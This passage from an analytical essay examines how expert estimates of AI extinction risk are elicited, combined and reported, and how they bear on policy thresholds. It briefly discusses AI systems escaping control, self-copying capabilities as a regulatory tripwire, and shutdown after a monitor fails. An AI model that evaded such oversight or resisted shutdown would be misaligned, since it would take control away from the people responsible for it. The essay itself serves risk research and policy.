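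But like the XPT's short-run questions, they would test knowledge of today's systems, not of the later steps where people disagree most. Accuracy on the XPT's questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, so weighting experts by their accuracy on such questions might barely change the final estimate.

The scores are also weak evidence of how well an expert can estimate very small probabilities. They test whether the expert's 5% and 95% points are in the right place, and someone can do that very well with no idea whether a risk is one in 10,000 or one in ten million. An analyst could sensibly use performance weights for the early steps of a chain, where the test questions are relevant, and report estimates for the later steps without weights.

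### Who counts as the informed community

The result of an expert panel on AI catastrophe depends largely on who is chosen, and there is no broad agreement on who counts as an expert, as there is in seismology. Candidates include machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers, security specialists, historians of technology and superforecasters. Suppose every safety researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and everyone else puts it at 0.1%. If safety researchers make up half the panel, the mean is about 5%. If they make up one member in 20, it is about 0.6%. The median rises from 0.1% to 10% when they become a majority.

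The SSHAC definition helps a little, because it refers to what people would think after seeing the evidence. Most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", so their opinions are not yet informed in this sense. But safety researchers may know just as little about how institutions respond to disasters. Each group would have to study the other's subject before anyone counted its answers.

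The answers still formed two clusters after the 2023 adversarial collaboration, even though it gave the sceptics far more preparation than most panels do. An integrator who followed the SSHAC rules would report both clusters and estimate what share of the informed community belongs to each. Those shares would also be disputed, but a survey of people who had done the reading could measure them.

### Narrower risks from AI

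Formal methods work better when the harm is closer to things that have already happened. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model divides an attack into steps and uses estimates of the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models simulating experts, judged how those quantities would change as AI systems scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. A computer simulation then combined the estimates. Small effects compound in such a model, so a 50% increase in each of the four quantities would raise the expected damage about fivefold.

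*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows more directly from nuclear engineering. Assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities and trace how each could lead to harm. This should reduce the number of paths to harm they overlook, though the probabilities for many paths still come from judgement.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. Assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Superforecasters also expected AI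 to raise the risk, but by less.

The institute has since said that superforecasters and domain experts "tend to be relatively aligned" on AI's contribution to biological and cyber risk. The claim about cyber risk is harder for outsiders to check because some of the institute's research on it has been private. The two groups also nearly agreed in LEAP's forecasts of a major AI-driven harm by 2050.

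Most of the biology experts agreed that AI would reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but tests then showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in 2025. The panel could respond to that result because it had already estimated the risk if AI reached that level. Its figures can't simply be extended to extinction, which would kill 80,000 times as many people as the epidemic the panel was asked about.

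## Combining and reporting the answers

Even experts on a well-run panel give different answers, and whoever publishes them usually wants a single number. The rule for combining the answers can change that number by orders of magnitude, and readers who see only the number can't tell that the experts disagreed.

### Five answers and three rules

Suppose five experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at one in a billion, one in a million, 0.1%, 3% and 30%. An analyst could combine them in three common ways:

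- The mean adds the five probabilities and divides by five.
- The median is the middle answer.
- The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability. Here the odds multiply to 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰, and the fifth root is about 0.0001. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

The table shows what happens when one expert changes their answer.

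| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 6.6% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Lowest becomes one in a quadrillion | 6.6% | 0.1% | 0.0007% |
| Lowest becomes zero | 6.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Highest becomes 60% | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0.014% |

With the original answers, the mean is more than 600 times the geometric mean of odds, a difference of 2.8 orders of magnitude. If one expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, even if the other four are almost certain of extinction.

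The rules give closer results on the XPT's data, which include many more answers near the centre. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion* converts 163 answers on extinction by AI into yearly risks and leaves out the seven zeros. The mean is 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%, so the highest is 22 times the lowest. Replacing the zeros with one in a quadrillion would cut the geometric mean to about a third of its value. The choice of rule still matters much less than the choice of person, since even the middle 90% of answers span more than five orders of magnitude.

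### When each rule makes sense

The mean is right if one expert has the correct probability and nobody knows which. Each of the five then has a 20% chance of being that expert, and the overall probability is 0.2 × 30% + 0.2 × 3% + … = 6.6%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean partly because it limits the damage from one unreliable answer. With five experts, no single expert can move the mean by more than 20 percentage points. The mean also keeps the probabilities of mutually exclusive, exhaustive outcomes adding up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The mean is 33.3% for every outcome, but the geometric mean of odds is 32.5%, so the three add up to only about 97%.

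The mean's weakness is that it barely reflects low answers, however good the reasons for them. In two examples from commenters on the essay, nine people put a probability at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100.

- The question is whether a lottery ticket will win. The tenth person is simply wrong, and anyone who trusts the mean will waste money on tickets.
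- The question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people make a rough guess from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so the nine are wrong.

No formula can tell these cases apart from the ten numbers. The analyst has to know why people gave them.

The median suits a panel in which a few answers may be careless or mistyped, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. But it can change sharply when people join or leave the panel. Two more answers of one in a million would lower the five experts' median from 0.1% to one in a million, while two more of 10% would raise it to 3%. The medians for several outcomes also may not add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues use means instead when LEAP asks people to divide 100%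 among scenarios.

The geometric mean of odds treats an extreme answer as a sign of strong evidence. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who had all followed the same stream of news but stopped at different times. Those who had followed it longest tended to give more extreme probabilities, and the geometric mean of odds gave better forecasts than the average of the probabilities. The method fails when an extreme answer has no good reason behind it, because a single answer close enough to zero can pull the result arbitrarily close to zero.

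This rule also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the answers before or after accounting for shared evidence. Suppose all five experts learn something that multiplies their estimated odds of extinction by ten. The rule gives 0.1% in either order. The mean gives 21% if the experts update before the analyst combines their answers, but 41% if the analyst combines the answers and then updates.

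### Trimming the extremes

Trimming drops the highest and lowest answers before averaging. For the five experts, it lowers the mean from 6.6% to 1.0%. The mean falls because trimming removes the highest answer, 30%. Dropping only that answer would lower the mean to 0.8%, while dropping only the lowest, one in a billion, would raise it to 8.3%.

Trimming extreme answers is reasonable if they are usually mistakes, but harmful if the most worried person has noticed something the others missed. An analyst who wants to trim should decide how much before seeing the answers. The Department of Energy instead left out Livermore's fifth expert on ground shaking after seeing the answers.

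### Pushing the result further out

Some analysts make a combined forecast more extreme, reasoning that each expert has only part of the evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence against an event and moves to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so someone with both pieces should divide the odds by nine and answer 10%, which is lower than either expert's estimate.

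The usual method, extremising, raises the combined odds to a power greater than 1. One advocate suggests 2.5 as a rule of thumb. That power lowers the five experts' combined estimate from 0.01% to one in 8.7 billion, which is below the most sceptical expert's answer.

This pushes the forecast away from 50%, but it should push it away from wherever the experts started. If the two experts had started at 10% and separately risen to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%. If the five experts had all started at one in a million, applying the same power of 2.5 to their movement from that starting point would give 10%. The two results, 10% and one in 8.7 billion, are nine orders of magnitude apart. Nobody knows where experts on AI extinction start from, so extremising their estimates seems a bad idea.

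### Tests on more ordinary questions

Researchers have compared the rules on questions whose answers later became known. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested them on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median, and extremising improved it further. In 1978 David Seaver had found little difference between the mean and the geometric mean when 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions.

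A later comparison used nearly 850 resolved questions from Metaculus. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped about twice as much as switching from the mean to the geometric mean. Extremising the weighted geometric mean by a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score, because the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

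These tests are weak evidence about how to combine extinction estimates as far apart as one in a billion and 30%. Seaver's participants gave probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the Metaculus comparison covered forecasts from 1% to 99%. When all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than three percentage points.

Combining forecasts generally helps. On the XPT questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. That result supports using some kind of average, but doesn't show which one would work best on the extinction questions.

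### The case of "Dissolving AI Risk"

*Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, reports a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave a probability for each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument without his 2070 deadline.

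A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result stood for a world we might be living in. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The 1.6% estimate is the geometric mean of odds over all 5,000 results. The essay contrasts it with a "naive" estimate of 18.7%, which ignores uncertainty about the steps.

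Multiplying the steps' probabilities lets low answers dominate, because high answers can't offset them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% doesn't raise the result. The essay concludes that "means are misleading" and that we probably live in a low-risk world.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no other civilisations. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion civilisations or none. The mean would be five billion, but seeing none would be no surprise. The mean does mislead in that case, because it measures how many civilisations to expect, when the question is whether there are any.

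For AI, each simulated world already has a probability of catastrophe, and the mean of those probabilities is the overall chance of catastrophe. One commenter objected on these grounds and calculated that the mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. So the simulation itself only halved the naive estimate, and changing the kind of average then divided the result by six.

A bet shows why the arithmetic mean is the right figure for calculating expected losses. Suppose a game is equally likely to be one you win 1% of the time or one you win 49% of the time. On average, you win a quarter of such games. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you gain an average of $5 per game. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds, which gives a 9% chance of winning, would expect to lose $11 per game and refuse to play.

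The geometric mean also depends on how someone describes their uncertainty. Here are three descriptions of the same 10% risk:

| Description | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk | 10% | 4.6% |
| 90% chance of a 0.1% risk, 10% chance of a 99.1% risk | 10% | 0.3% |

The descriptions can matter for research, because in the last case finding out which kind of world we live in would be very valuable. Someone who can't find out faces the same chance of disaster under each description.

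The simulation also treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's uncertainty. Suppose Ann gives each of two steps a 90% probability and Bob gives each 10%. Multiplying the steps gives 81% for Ann and 1% for Bob, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random adds two combinations at 9%, a total neither of them believes, and lowers the mean to 25%. According to the essay itself, the method breaks down when the answers to different steps are linked.

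Each person in LEAP gives a range, so its analysts can separate individual uncertainty from disagreement between people. The two are about equally large. Murphy and colleagues show the total spread by averaging everyone's probability distributions. They note that such an average can be miscalibrated even when every expert is well calibrated, so it works better as a summary of opinion than as a forecast.

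The objections don't affect the essay's advice to look at the whole distribution. The step that best separated the essay's low-risk worlds from its high-risk ones was whether people could stop a misaligned AI from gaining control, and readers couldn't have learned that from the 1.6% or 9.65% figure.

### What a headline median leaves out

The five experts' median is 0.1%, and a panel that answered 0.05%, 0.08%, 0.1%, 0.15% and 0.2% would have the same median. The first panel's answers span 8.5 orders of magnitude and the second's only 0.6, but a newspaper that printed only the median would leave out this difference.

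A median reported alone can hide how much experts disagree. In LEAP's first surveys, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

The published summary of LEAP's ninth wave has the same gap. A median of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, if progress is rapid, could come from a panel whose answers are mostly between 4% and 6%, or from one split between people near zero and people near 50%. The summary does give AI's share of the total catastrophic risk, which can't be calculated from the medians alone. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that share for each respondent and then took the median, so the result describes how respondents divide the risk.

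### A standard for reporting

A report on estimates of AI catastrophe should contain the following:

1. Every individual answer, without names if necessary, and a chart of them on a logarithmic scale. If some answers are close to 100%, the scale should show the logarithm of the odds. The XPT's organisers published their raw data, but their charts used an ordinary scale and cut off the highest answers. One reader took 10% to be the superforecasters' highest estimate of extinction by 2030, when the highest first-round answer was 21.9%. The report also gave a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points beside a median of 0.0001%, which says very little about how the low answers differ.

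2. The number of zeros in each group. Six of the seven zeros for extinction by AI came from superforecasters, so leaving them out removes sceptics mainly from one side of the dispute.

3. Separate results for each group, with the number of people. Hadshar does this for the XPT. Combining all the nonzero answers would give a median of about 1% for 2100, well above the superforecasters' 0.38% and well below the AI experts' 3%. Group sizes matter even more for subgroups. Among the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's answers, the AI experts' median was only 0.24%, but that group contained five people.

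4. The exact wording of the question and the dates of the survey. LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, and the first version of the results described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone can be nearly certain that 23% of a panel will choose an answer, so the two statements mean different things. After readers pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording. Dates matter because the news moves quickly. Two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, so the panel's forecasts of government restrictions could not take that into account.

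5. Answers before and after any discussion or new information, matched by person. A median can stay still while half the panel moves up and the other half moves down. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions is a good start, but the comparison should include only people who took part both times.

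6. The reasons behind the highest and lowest answers. Hadshar lists many arguments from the XPT teams on both sides but doesn't connect them to individual numbers, so a reader can't tell whether an answer of one in a hundred billion came from a detailed argument or from somebody adding zeros.

7. More than one combined figure, if the report combines answers at all, with the rule for each. Choosing one result to publicise can distort a survey even when every figure is correct. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people had cited researchers' forecasts for automating every task far more widely than their much later forecasts for automating every occupation.

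For the imaginary five-person panel, a report that met this standard could still be short:

In March, five AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. After a day of discussion, their answers were one in a billion, one in a million, 0.1%, 3% and 30%. The highest answer had been 40% before the discussion, and the other four did not change. The median is 0.1%, the mean 6.6% and the geometric mean of odds 0.01%. The researcher who answered 30% expects companies to deploy systems they can't control. The researcher who answered one in a billion thinks some people would survive any attack, and did not allow for the chance that this argument is wrong.

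## Acting on estimates this far apart

Officials who receive estimates ranging from one in a billion to 30% still have to decide which precautions to pay for. A precaution is worth its cost only if the probability of disaster is above some threshold, so officials can decide without knowing who is right if all the estimates fall on the same side of that threshold.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution costing C would remove a share r of that probability. The precaution lowers the expected loss by p × r × L, so it is worth taking when that product is larger than C:

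p > C/(rL)

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The table applies this figure to three invented precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Worth it at 0.1%? | Worth it at 10%? |
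|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for new AI models | $1 billion | 1% | 1 in 34,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Research programme | $100 billion | 10% | 1 in 3,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Long pause in AI development | $10 trillion | 50% | 1 in 170 | No | Yes |

At one in a billion or one in a million, none of the three is worthwhile, so the thousandfold difference between those estimates doesn't change any of the decisions. The estimates of 0.1% and 10% differ only by a factor of 100, but they lead to opposite decisions about the pause. The XPT medians for 2100, 0.38% and 3%, also lead to opposite decisions, because the threshold for the pause is about 0.6%.

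Disagreement about r matters as much as disagreement about p. If the pause removed only 5% of the risk, its threshold would rise to 6%, and the AI experts' estimate of 3% would no longer justify it. If the pause increased the risk, perhaps by letting a careless competitor take the lead, no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

Confusing a relative reduction in risk with an absolute one can also enormously change the expected number of lives saved. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save over eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points. If they instead remove 0.1% of a 1% risk, they save about 80,000 lives in expectation, and if the risk is one in a million, about eight.

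### How values move the threshold

Jones calculates how much a country should spend if AI carries a one-time risk of extinction ten years from now. In his baseline, half the risk cannot be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He places no value on future generations. The rows for the two XPT medians come from solving his equation with the same assumptions, and they treat forecasts for 2100 as if all the risk came ten years from now.

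| Risk without any spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 5% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | 27% |

The eightfold gap between the medians becomes a fivefold gap in recommended spending, and even the lower figure would be about $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. If the risk is below about 0.24%, recommended spending is zero. That cutoff is much higher than the thresholds for testing and research in the earlier table because Jones assumes that money buys far less safety. When he varied his assumptions at random, with risks between 0% and 2%, recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

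Growiec and Prettner ask a different question: how large a chance of immediate extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for the wealth that advanced AI could bring? They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of up to 40% after AI takes over the economy. The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in their model measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. These are their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate:

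| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table shows 0.28%.) With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so enormous wealth can compensate for a large risk. With a higher coefficient, welfare approaches a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth can compensate for only a small risk of losing everything.

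The acceptable risk therefore varies by 4.6 orders of magnitude even among people who agree on every fact. Someone with a coefficient of 1 would accept a risk of up to 45%, while someone with a coefficient of 1.5 would accept no more than 0.28%. Both XPT medians lie between these limits, so the first person would accept either risk and the second would reject both. The comparison is loose because the model's risk is conditional on AI having already taken over, but here the decision depends on people's values rather than on which forecast they believe.

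### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to putting p(doom) into such formulas at all. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI:

- Past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these says anything about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
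- Theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can combine the frequency of small impacts with physics to estimate the risk. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but even a correct date would not give the chance of losing control.
- Personal judgement. Forecasters can ask for trust without explaining their reasoning if they have a good enough track record, but a record on ordinary questions can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

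Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never answers below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Those figures assume that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, but that is still far more than anyone will ever answer.

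Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, especially when the limits burden some people more than others, as restrictions on the open release of AI models would. A 10% probability of catastrophe, given without explanation, does not meet that requirement. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

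This is a strong argument against using one person's number to justify an expensive restriction. It is weaker support for their other conclusion, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a restriction would raise it. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

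Another commenter pointed out that a single p(doom) doesn't show how much a policy would change the risk. If people were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. A government needs to know the probability of catastrophe both with and without the policy. For AI, the probability without the policy is hard even to define, because companies already make their products more controllable for commercial reasons.

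titotal thinks the estimates are too uncertain to be informative and more likely to confuse people than to help them. That may be too sweeping. titotal's own argument about asteroids concludes that the chance of deliberate misuse is below one in 10,000, and an upper limit like that can settle a decision without a precise estimate.

Several critics in autumn 2026 worried more about how the numbers affect the public. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team will take it for an expert estimate, although the field has no record of predicting such events. Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign and says that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing, such as fraud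 with faked videos.

Harford doubts that even an accurate forecast would help much. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company needed to know whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 3% would still not know what to guard against.

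### The case for using them

Karger told 80,000 Hours that officials rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Participants in a hearing about AI and extinction already assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Critics can at least say that published estimates are too high or too low and explain why. Karger compares publishing such estimates to the surveys that have collected economic forecasters' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

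The threshold formula supports him. A government that accepts the costs and effects in the first table but rejects the pause is acting as if the risk were below one in 170. It may be right, but stating that assumption would let others challenge it. Karger concedes to the critics that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers and easier to use an analyst's account of what could go wrong.

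Price argues that a policymaker may not need a precise number. Under his principle of "big bang, low bar", the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals work this way when they investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack. Price takes his standard from commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year with 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Nearly everyone in the XPT who gave a nonzero answer for 2100 put the risk from AI above that limit.

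The obvious objection is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to destroy a trillion worlds if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, a large enough loss seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. In the formula, the threshold falls towards zero as L grows, so anyone who can describe a big enough disaster could block any project. This problem also arises in practice with particle colliders. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a cost-benefit analysis "looks extremely unfavorable" for such projects even before it counts future lives.

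Price replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities that leading scientists give are far from tiny. This works for someone who gives those estimates some weight, but it won't persuade someone who is confident that the risk is one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that the estimates carry any authority. Price's principle justifies only investigating a danger, and a pause costing $10 trillion would still have to meet a separate threshold.

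### Ranges and robust choices

A decision-maker who can't defend a single probability can use a range. If the range runs from 0.1% to 10%, the testing and research in the first table are worthwhile at every probability in it, so the government can go ahead with both. The pause is worthwhile at only some of those probabilities, so the government needs a further rule to decide whether to pause.

One such rule is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the gap in value between the option chosen and the best one available. If the risk is 0.1%, pausing wastes $8.3 trillion. If it is 10%, failing to pause forgoes a net benefit of $160 trillion. The rule therefore favours the pause, but only because the range extends to 10%. If the range stopped at 0.5%, the pause would never be worth its cost. People who disagreed about the probability will disagree about where the range should end, and whoever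 gives the highest credible estimate strongly influences the result.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Only one face in six is certain to have a star, and he calls this the Belief in a star. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. A person asked for a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible faces, but that answer wouldn't show how much of the die was hidden.

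The same method can change how a large disagreement looks. Lohn gives each expert three numbers that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He takes the probability to be the first number divided by the sum of the first two. These invented answers reproduce the starting medians of the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
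|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The probabilities differ 250-fold, but both sides may have equally little evidence for a catastrophe. If so, they disagree about the evidence for safety. Nobody asked the participants about this, but it would be easy to test by asking experts how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and for safety.

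The extra numbers would also be guesses, and combining them can bring back the original problem. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### Rankings and tripwires

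Some decisions don't require absolute probabilities. An agency with a fixed budget for preventing extinction only has to know where the next dollar would remove the most risk. If forecasters exaggerate the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics by the same factor of 1,000, the ranking stays the same. Karger told 80,000 Hours that even if the XPT's figures are too high or too low, it is important to record how they compare. But a ranking can't show how large the budget should be, and it will mislead if people exaggerate some risks more than others.

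A government can also decide in advance how it will respond to a particular warning sign. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends rules that regulators can apply early, scale up and adapt quickly as conditions change. The tests for self-copying AI discussed in the adversarial collaboration would make a natural trigger. According to Karger, the sceptics as a group would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if a model turned out to have the abilities those tests look for, which would put them above the 0.6% threshold for the pause. They could therefore agree now to a pause that begins only if testers find those abilities, without accepting the concerned group's other beliefs.

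Some sceptics, such as Blake, would hardly change their estimates, and the concerned participants would think that waiting for the tripwire was already too dangerous. A tripwire also needs a definition that will still measure what it was meant to measure when the tripwire is reached. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour forecasts of AI milestones over forecasts of extinction, mention a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%, but the question was about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which AI can pass without being able to do most jobs.

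### Safety goals and safety margins for reactors

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem after they stopped endorsing WASH-1400's estimate of the overall risk. They kept using probabilities but did not let safety depend on them alone. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of prompt death from all other accidents, with a similar limit for cancer. The commission's staff also use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

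WASH-1400's best estimate of one in 20,000 would meet that benchmark, but the upper end of its range, one in 4,000, would not. A regulator who relied on the benchmark alone would have to resolve this fivefold difference before knowing whether a plant was safe enough.

Other rules apply whatever the calculated risk is. Safety systems must still work if any single component fails. The emergency cooling must keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after a pipe breaks. A containment building must surround the reactor even if the operator calculates that the core will almost never melt. An operator can use a risk calculation to ask for a looser requirement, but the commission still expects the plant to keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins. The containment at Three Mile Island would have worked just as well whether the chance of a melt had been one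 in 20,000 or one in 2,000.

Safety margins still depend on judgements of probability. Somebody has to decide which accidents a plant must withstand, and that decision can be wrong, as it was at Fukushima, where the sea wall was too low for the tsunami that hit it. But engineers can use records and physics to argue about the height of a wave, which is easier than arguing about the chance of every possible disaster at once.

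AI developers could adopt similar rules without agreeing on p(doom). A regulator might require that people can still shut a system down after its monitor has failed, and refuse to count two copies of the same model as separate safeguards. Setting a safety margin would be harder. Reactor engineers know roughly how hot the fuel can get before its casing fails, so they can keep it well below that temperature, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its safeguards stop working.
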